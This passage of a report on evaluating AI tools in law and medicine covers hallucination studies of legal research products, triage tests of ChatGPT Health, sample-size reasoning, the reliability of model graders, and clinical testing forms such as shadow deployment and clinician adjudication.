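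LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on a little over one in six, about the same as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Close to half of its direct answers contained a hallucination, versus about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A coverage grid therefore needs to show refusals separately, because otherwise a product can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

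Answer length also explains part of the difference between the two tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so a Westlaw answer had more room for at least one false statement. The extra errors are still a problem for a lawyer, who has to check every sentence.

The study's main strength is its range of questions. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) later used the same four categories to examine eight systems that researchers had assembled from general models and search methods. Its questions concern the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code.

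| Type of question | Magesh and colleagues | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 268 |
| Specific to a place or time, such as an overturned case | 70 | 3 |
| Based on a false premise | 22 | 13 |
| Recall of simple facts | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 202 | 317 |

The larger test has almost no questions in the second row, although lawyers usually ask about a particular court and current law. Magesh and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations in this category than in the others. In one hallucinated answer, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Das and colleagues found that between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported or false claim, depending on the system and the body of law. Their 317 questions support that finding, but can't be used to measure how well any system copes with a change in the law.

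The two studies also differ on questions with false premises. The commercial tools were most accurate on these questions, while Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on them in an additional set written by legal experts. Neither result is firm, because one study had 22 such questions and the other had 13 in its main set.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticises the Stanford-led study's coverage as narrow because it tested only a few products with one set of questions and didn't report separate results by jurisdiction or type of document. The criticism is fair, since a firm that practises in Ohio can't tell from a national average how the tool handles Ohio law. But the study did include questions that depend on jurisdiction, and most tests of legal AI don't.

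The products have changed since 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the same 202 questions on the new versions. The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study. It tested newer Westlaw and Lexis+ tools that survey the law of all 50 US states. Its 1,647 yes-or-no questions asked whether a given state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance, and the answer key came from a compilation by government lawyers.

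| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing rules found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |

Lexis+ AI scores only six points higher on accuracy than Westlaw's tool, and a lawyer using it would miss most of the rules that exist. A lawyer using Westlaw's tool would waste time on nonexistent rules. Missing rules is the worse error for a company that needs to know where it must comply.

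There are two reasons to treat these numbers with care. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background information that the other systems received. The answer key was also incomplete. When the researchers checked the apparent errors made by their own system, STARA, they found that the government lawyers had overlooked many real rules. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so some of the Westlaw answers counted as false may have been right.

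Independent testers also depend on the companies' cooperation. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published a test of ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third company, vLex, withdrew before publication, as LawSites reported in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The report's favourable results therefore don't apply to the products that most lawyers are likely to have. In April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). This is a reason to repeat the 2024 test, although one brief does not establish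 an error rate.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. In February, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety test, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises.

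To test ChatGPT Health, researchers wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 versions of each scenario and 960 answers in total. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency but recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases and too little in 52% of emergencies. An average over all 960 answers would have made both problems harder to see.

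The researchers also found that the chatbot showed alerts for a suicide crisis line more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves. A maker who tested only whether the alert could appear would have missed this.

OpenAI replied that the study judged immediate decisions in a controlled setting. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that in real use, users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment of risk (*ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds*). In terms of the grid, OpenAI is objecting that the study covered the wrong type of conversation.

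A more damaging problem is that only four of the 60 scenarios had "emergency department now" as their single correct answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, after examining the released data. Two of the four scenarios described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One scenario in each pair included measurements and the other gave only symptoms. The 52% is therefore 33 of 64 answers, from 16 versions of each of the four scenarios. Strokes and severe allergic reactions, which Mount Sinai says the chatbot handled well, did not count towards it.

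The 33 missed emergencies came from 28 of 32 asthma answers (88%) and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis answers (16%), so the headline figure averages two very different results. A physician who reviewed the asthma cases for the second study did not agree that they required the emergency department. The original finding still shows that ChatGPT Health disagreed with three physicians about asthma, but it is weak evidence about emergencies in general because the cases behind it leave out nearly every other kind.

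Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the scenarios, without the 16 variations, on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. They compared the original exam-like prompt, which required a letter from A to D, with versions worded as a patient might write them. The table shows how many of 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and where they disagreed, the table gives both counts.

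| Emergency | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of emergencies missed | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The models' miss rate for the same patients was 17% or 50%, depending on the required answer format. The free-text answers that counted as misses typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a measurement was high or symptoms returned. The study's scale had no level for "today", so the graders had to choose the nearest one, and they rated all of these answers as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours.

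Answering by letter does not always help. In an earlier experiment by the same team with a different asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. A test should therefore use the product's answer format. The sorter's maker should test its one-word labels, and a chatbot's maker should test full replies.

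The retest partly supports OpenAI's objection. In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included at least one question. But the models never received a reply from the patient, so neither study shows whether a second message would have led to the right decision. A patient who can't find a glucose meter may stop writing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model receives the same facts when it asks for them, and scoring the advice at the end of the conversation. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

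## How many cases are needed, and who grades them

The finding that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies came from only four scenarios. An auditor can calculate how many cases a test needs to support a claimed error rate, but the calculation assumes that someone recognises every error. Recognising every error is hard when a product's output is free text and experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

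### The rule of three

Suppose the message sorter labels 600 messages without an error. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a sorter that mislabels one in 1,000 messages will often label 600 correctly. The auditor needs to know the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with an error-free result.

If the true error rate is p, the sorter has a chance of 1 − p of getting one message right, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n independent messages right. By convention, the auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

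(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate when there are no errors in n independent cases. For 600 messages, the limit is 0.5%. An auditor who wants 99% confidence can use 4.6 instead of 3, which raises the limit to about 0.8%.

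Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 30 of the 600 messages came from patients recovering from surgery, the limit for those patients is 3/30, or about 10%. A maker trying to show an error rate below 0.5% for each of the sorter's five subjects would need 600 error-free cases in each, or 3,000 in total.

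Many published safety tests are too small for the claims people base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 requests, but the largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100.

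### Tests that find some errors

Most tests find a few errors, which raises the upper limit on the error rate. The table shows how many urgent messages the test must include before the auditor can say, with 95% confidence, that the sorter misses no more than 5% of urgent messages.

| Urgent messages missed in the test | Urgent messages needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |
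| 8 | 286 |

The sorter met its 5% limit in two earlier tests, but its true miss rate could be higher. It missed 4 of 80 urgent messages in one test, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 11%, and 14 of 300 in the other, which is consistent with a rate as high as about 7%. The test plan should therefore state whether the pass mark applies to the observed miss rate or to the upper limit on the true rate. Using the upper limit is safer for patients but requires a larger test.

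A very small test is also risky for the maker, because a good sorter will often fail it. A sorter that misses only 2.5% of urgent messages would get through 59 of them without a miss 22% of the time. The same sorter would pass a test with 311 urgent messages and nine allowed misses about 75% of the time.

The FDA has not said how many cases it expects for generative AI. According to Lenz, the agency acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that sample sizes are a challenge and asks for suggestions.

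### Repeated runs and long conversations

The rule of three applies to independent cases, and a maker can easily count too many. Suppose the maker runs each of 60 messages ten times and reports 600 correct labels. If the sorter labels a message correctly once, it will probably do so all ten times, so the extra runs reveal little about how it will label new messages. In the extreme case, where all ten runs always agree, the test has 60 independent cases and the upper limit on the error rate is 5% instead of 0.5%.

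The effective number of independent cases is usually between the number of messages and the number of outputs. If each message is run m times and the results for the same message have a correlation of r, the effective number is roughly the total number of outputs divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten runs per message and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 outputs are equivalent to about 109 independent cases, and the upper limit is 2.8%.

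Repeated runs are still useful for finding unstable answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran harmful requests through a small Llama model under 20 combinations of random settings. A single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of requests, and using three runs reduced this to about 5%. A maker can run every message three times and mark it as failed if any run misses an emergency, but the sample size is still the number of messages, not the number of runs.

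The turns of one conversation are also related, because a chatbot that misunderstands the patient in the first turn will probably give bad advice in the next four. Separate marks for the same conversation are related too. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared a model grader with trained annotators on 3,864 yes-or-no items and found 95.4% agreement, with a margin of error of 0.66 percentage points. But the items came from 108 sessions in each of two languages, about 18 items per session, and the margin was calculated as if all the items were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 within sessions would widen it to about 1.1 points.

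One remedy is to resample whole groups. The computer draws conversations at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test had, then recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the error rate is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, resampled whole scientific papers because comments on the same paper are related.

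### Pieces Technologies

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. The state alleged that these claims were false, misleading or deceptive under Texas consumer protection law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

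The attorney general's press release went further than the settlement by calling the figures "likely inaccurate", as Healthcare Dive reported. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement and that it stood by its rate. The settlement doesn't include the true rate or the number of summaries the company had checked, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

By the rule of three, supporting Pieces' advertised limit of 1 severe error in 100,000 outputs with 95% confidence requires checking 3 ÷ 0.00001, or 300,000, independent outputs without finding a severe error. If the checks find one, the number required rises to about 474,000. If a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work. Pieces had enough outputs to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney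 general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries. At exactly the advertised limit, about 54 of them would contain a severe error.

The checkers must also be able to find the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, whenever a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If Pieces' checkers caught only 80% of severe errors, they would need 375,000 clean checks.

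The settlement runs for five years. If Pieces advertises a measurement of its generative AI's output, it must explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It may not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests them. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the products are for, and what limitations and risks to patients it knows or should reasonably know about.

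The definition of an error rate matters as much as the number. A "severe hallucination" might mean any invented diagnosis, or only one that a doctor acted on. The rate might be per summary or per statement. If each summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one per 2,000 summaries, or about 2,700 in the 5.4 million summaries.

### Rubrics and expert disagreement

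For the message sorter, grading means comparing a one-word label with the clinicians' label. Grading a tool that drafts replies requires a rubric, a list of the things a good answer must contain and must avoid. Suppose a patient writes, four days after a hip replacement, that one calf is swollen and sore. Graders might check whether the reply tells the patient to get medical help the same day, whether it mentions a possible blood clot, and whether it avoids inventing facts about the operation. A reply that misses the first item, for example by suggesting the patient wait until Monday, should fail even if it is kind, clear and accurate and meets every other item.

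A language model can give high marks to legal exam answers that examiners fail. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reviews a Polish study in which a language model graded three AI-written court judgments using the examiners' own criteria and solution. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends defining such errors before grading starts, although nobody has tested whether that would have corrected the model's grades in this case.

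Expert graders disagree a lot, though somewhat less when they use a rubric. When 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German practice law exams without a point scheme, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. In another German study that Nagl reviews, a grading scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94. Graders agree more on yes-or-no items than on finer scales, partly because yes-or-no items record less detail.

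Doctors can also disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), two independent clinicians judged whether 50 chatbot answers showed enough caution when the patient had left out important facts. One accepted 26 of the answers and the other accepted 35, so a product's score would be 18 percentage points higher if its maker used only the second clinician instead of only the first. At least two people should therefore grade each case separately, without knowing which product or version wrote the answer, and another person should settle disagreements. The maker should also report how often the original graders disagreed.

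### Independence from the maker and the developer

The FDA's discussion paper calls whoever judges an answer an adjudicator. According to Innolitics, the paper proposes that adjudicators be independent of both the product maker and the developer of the underlying model, and adds that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could maintain the test cases as well as judge the answers.

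If a chatbot is built on an OpenAI model, the expectation would rule out grading it with another OpenAI model or with a model the chatbot's maker trained. Innolitics reads the sentence as permission to use language models as graders if they are independent and qualified. This reading is reasonable, but the paper is not guidance, and Innolitics has lobbied for such graders since 2024 and sells help building them.

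A nominally independent grader can also lose its independence during development. A maker who rewrites a prompt fifty times and keeps the version that an outside model scores highest has fitted the product to that grader. This effect appeared in Nagl's earlier work with a strict grader of legal answers. The maker should develop the product with one grader and keep a different one for the final test.

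### How well model graders agree with experts

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) with physicians on five sets of medical cases. The models received the same scoring rules as the physicians. The table shows the best model for each set.

| Cases | Best model's agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
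|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Real emergency department cases | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, 19-point rubric | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Decisions about patient management | 84% (Claude) | 95% |

The table makes the models look better than they are individually because each row shows only the best model's result. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% to 30%. No model matched the physicians on all five sets, and a maker couldn't have known which model to choose until physicians had scored some answers.

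Those scores can also improve the grader. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per set, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points. On three of the five sets, it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. However, the model learns to grade like the physicians whose scores it was trained on, including any who are too lenient.

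*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies. Thirteen reported how often a model grader agreed with experts, and the rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so an auditor should check which kind of agreement a reported rate measures.

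When most replies are safe, even a useless grader that passes every reply can show high agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the difference by its largest possible value. A grader that passes every reply would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In one study in the review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

In law, Nagl reports a test in which model graders agreed with the majority view of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. A majority of three is steadier than any one attorney and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the models grade better than attorneys.

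The best evidence for model graders comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), in which a panel of models matched the original expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did. The advantage was large for reasoning quality (a correlation of 0.66 against 0.44) but tiny for safety (0.52 against 0.50). The second group also scored only 30 cases. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI graders, and another in which the best of five model graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A maker should therefore check a grader separately on each item of the rubric, because one that judges clarity well may still judge safety poorly.

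### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The maker can correct the model's measured error rate for the grader's mistakes if it knows the grader's sensitivity (the share of bad replies it flags) and specificity (the share of good replies it passes). The maker has to measure both on a sample of replies that experts have also graded.

The flagged replies are a mixture of bad ones that the grader caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

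flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model graders:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of replies. The estimated share of bad replies is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or 2.6%. In a test with 1,000 replies, about 26 are bad, and the grader flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 good ones, so more than half of its 50 flags are false alarms.

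The correction can also raise the estimate. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.995, the same 5% would mean a true rate of 7.6%.

The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the maker estimated the specificity of 0.97 from 200 good replies, of which the grader wrongly flagged six, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.94 to 0.99. That uncertainty alone would allow a true error rate anywhere from zero to nearly 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes even less stable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero.

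The formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the expert-graded sample and on everything else. A new system prompt that makes replies longer could break this assumption, so the maker should have experts grade a fresh sample after such a change. The formula corrects only the total, so it can't identify the five bad replies that the grader passed in the example.

### Cheap grading and shared errors

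A model can grade thousands of answers overnight, so it is practical to test rare situations and repeat the test after every change. It could also have made Pieces' claim easier to test. A grader with a specificity of 0.97 would wrongly flag about 9,000 of 300,000 good summaries. Clinicians could read those in 750 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for all 300,000. If the grader's sensitivity were 0.80, it would miss a fifth of the bad summaries, so the company would need to screen 375,000 summaries to compensate. That would add only about 190 hours of reading.

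This works only if the grader catches 80% of the product's severe errors. A maker may measure the grader's sensitivity by planting errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of model graders caught 87% of the planted errors, and adding a simple program that checked fixed rules raised the share to 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a necessary laboratory check.

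People invent the planted errors, though, and the product's own errors may be harder for another model to detect. If both models were trained on the same outdated guideline, the product will recommend the old dose and the grader will approve it. Suppose a grader catches 80% of planted errors but only 20% of the product's own, and wrongly flags 3% of good replies. If 10% of replies are bad, the grader would flag 4.7% of all replies. The correction, which assumes the 80% catch rate, would give an estimate of 2.2%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

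Afrasyab's study gives some evidence that model graders share a tendency to be lenient. Four model graders from four companies accepted between 66% and 84% of the 50 answers, while the stricter clinician accepted 52%. The graders also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. The study is small, its author was one of the human raters, and the more lenient clinician accepted 70%, which is within the models' range. Buckley and colleagues looked for the same favouritism in three models and found no systematic pattern. Still, using a grader from another company takes little extra effort and removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

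A panel of models from different companies can agree unanimously and still be wrong, because the models learn from much of the same text. The product's maker therefore needs clinicians to grade a random sample of its real answers, including those the models passed. If 2.6% of answers are bad, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 26 bad ones. That is enough to expose a model grader that catches only a fifth of bad answers, but too few to tell whether it catches 80% or 90%. For the most dangerous errors, such as telling a patient with a blood clot to wait, the maker can add more cases that clinicians have chosen and graded themselves.

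## Testing with real users and at the place of use

In the tests described so far, a tester chose the input and a grader judged the output. Once a product is in use, patients or staff decide what to type and what to do with the answer, often in a hurry. A product that passed every earlier test can therefore still fail. For example, a clinician may have marked a chatbot's reply as safe, but a real patient might leave out facts the chatbot needs or misunderstand its reply.

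### Good models in the hands of ordinary people

In an experiment led by the University of Oxford, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to the emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results and includes the publisher's press release.

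| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who used their normal sources.

The models could nearly always name a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, so most of the loss in the first column happened in the conversation. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people often didn't know what to tell the model, that small changes in wording led to very different answers, and that many replies mixed good and bad advice that people couldn't tell apart. One scenario was about a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath. Someone who typed only "I've had a baby and I'm always tired", leaving out the breathlessness,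 might have received sensible advice about sleep.

The participants weren't ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms better or worse than someone reading about them. All three models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The models alone chose the right action only a little more than half the time (second column), a weakness that a better model could fix. But any maker can repeat the comparison with its own product, and a large gap between the two rows would show that the model's score alone is a poor guide.

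Trained staff know better which facts matter, but they can make other mistakes. If the message sorter's first 300 "routine" labels are all correct, a nurse may start to skim the routine queue. The hospital would then lose the check meant to catch urgent messages the sorter misses. A nurse who is behind schedule may also ignore a correct "urgent" label, or open the message before the label appears.

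### What the FDA means by clinical confirmation

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would follow the tests on prepared cases with a second stage of testing, called clinical confirmation. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) compares the first stage to a doctor's board exams and the second to supervised practice. According to Innolitics, the FDA paper lists five forms of clinical confirmation, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure: retrospective evaluation, shadow deployment, standardised patients, clinician adjudication and a prospective study.

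Makers would not have to use all five forms. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA does not expect a prospective study in every case and is asking how makers should choose a form and justify their choice. Lenz considers all five reasonable and points to precedents for other kinds of device.

The maker also has to decide whose performance to measure and what to compare it with. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that, for some products, the FDA would evaluate the clinician and the software as a team. The agency also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with what patients would get without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. For the sorter, this could mean a comparison with nurses who read messages in the order they arrive.

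### Retrospective evaluation

In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the finished product on real past inputs. The sorter could label 5,000 of last year's messages, and clinicians could compare the labels with their own and check which patients went to hospital soon afterwards. This is the cheapest of the five forms and carries no risk to patients. It can reveal errors on colloquial messages that scripted cases would miss, and the maker can repeat it after every change. Where real data are scarce, the FDA would let makers add synthetic cases.

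Old records can make the task too easy, though. If the maker gives the sorter a whole message thread, the thread may include the nurse's reply telling the patient to call an ambulance. The maker therefore has to cut off each record at the point where the product would have received it.

Old patient records can't show how a patient would have responded to a chatbot, because they contain answers to the questions a doctor asked, and the chatbot might have asked different ones or none. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that many AI devices on the US market have been evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, although the FDA says that such tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

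### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the product runs on live cases and records its outputs, but the people providing care don't see them. The sorter would label every message as it arrived while the nurses carried on as before. This can expose wrong labels as well as faults in the connection to the hospital's systems, such as messages that arrive without the patient's age or labels that take ten minutes to appear.

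The main costs are connecting the product to the hospital's systems, protecting patients' data and paying clinicians to check the labels. The hospital also needs to decide in advance what to do if a hidden label reveals a danger. If the sorter marks a message about chest pain "urgent" and no nurse has opened it, someone has to be able to step in, even though doing so changes the results.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool showed green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians and used shadow deployment for the others, running the tool in the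 background without showing them its results.

Penda could therefore compare how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved when clinicians saw the alerts and when they didn't. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw them. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, so clinicians were often ignoring useful advice. Without the hidden alerts, Penda would have known how many problems remained, but not how many the clinicians would have fixed on their own.

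Other problems appeared only when clinicians used the tool. In an early design, it gave advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change the plan. After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that responses had become too slow because many clinics were now sending requests at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A shadow deployment in every clinic might have exposed the delay by putting the same load on the system, but it could not have shown that clinicians would ignore good alerts, because clinicians don't see the alerts in a shadow deployment.

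### Standardised patients

Standardised patients, which medical schools also use, are trained actors who present the same case the same way each time. An actor can follow a rule such as "mention the swollen leg only if asked" to test whether a chatbot asks the right questions. The maker can also test rare emergencies without endangering anyone, and compare two versions of the product on the same cases.

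Testing with actors quickly becomes time-consuming as cases are added. Sixty scenarios, each played by three actors in separate 20-minute conversations, take 60 hours, not counting training or grading. The results also don't show how often each situation occurs in practice. Actors know their symptoms and aren't in pain, so they may describe them more clearly than patients would. A maker could reduce this problem by recruiting some ordinary people who receive only a short description, as the Oxford-led team did.

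Using another language model to simulate patients is much cheaper than testing with real people. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is considering virtual patients for automated testing and asks how makers should account for their differences from real ones. In the Oxford-led experiment, however, neither benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the problems that arose with human users, according to Scimex. A maker can use simulated patients to find faults early, but shouldn't treat the results as evidence about human users.

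### Clinician adjudication

In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge how the product handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which decisions involved it. This method suits products whose answers can be good in several ways, but it is expensive. According to FDA records, one of the agency's scientists at its 2024 advisory meeting called expert evaluation adaptable and clinically relevant, but also resource-intensive and subjective.

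An experiment in Nigeria shows how much the assessment of a care plan depends on what the adjudicators know about the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 visits to two private clinics in the city of Kano. A health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, then judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for three common conditions, and three academic physicians judged some of the cases from the written notes alone.

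The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their choice of tests for 33%. The changes helped by some measures but not by others.

| Source of the judgement | Finding |
|---|---|
| Health workers | Overwhelmingly found the comments helpful |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | Rated the revised plans higher |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | Saw little or no improvement |
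| Laboratory tests | Fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more for urinary infections and anaemia; no significant rise in cases detected |

If a health worker fails to notice a symptom, the notes can be complete and consistent but describe the wrong illness. A physician who has examined the patient can detect this error, but the model and later readers of the notes cannot. Missing facts were only part of the problem, however. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

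The health workers were also poor at screening out bad advice. The model made an average of 3.75 suggestions per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed around a third of all suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Many makers list human review as a safeguard, and this result suggests that they should measure how many bad outputs the reviewers catch.

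Several features of the study limit how far its results generalise. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many cases were harder than their usual work. They also knew that their plans would not affect treatment, which may have made them less careful. A physician's plan isn't always right, although the laboratory tests provided a partial check. The blinding also failed at first because a software error always showed the physicians the original plan before the revised one. The researchers therefore excluded 169 visits from the analysis of the physicians' ratings. An auditor reviewing such a study should ask to see how the order of the plans was assigned.

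### Prospective studies

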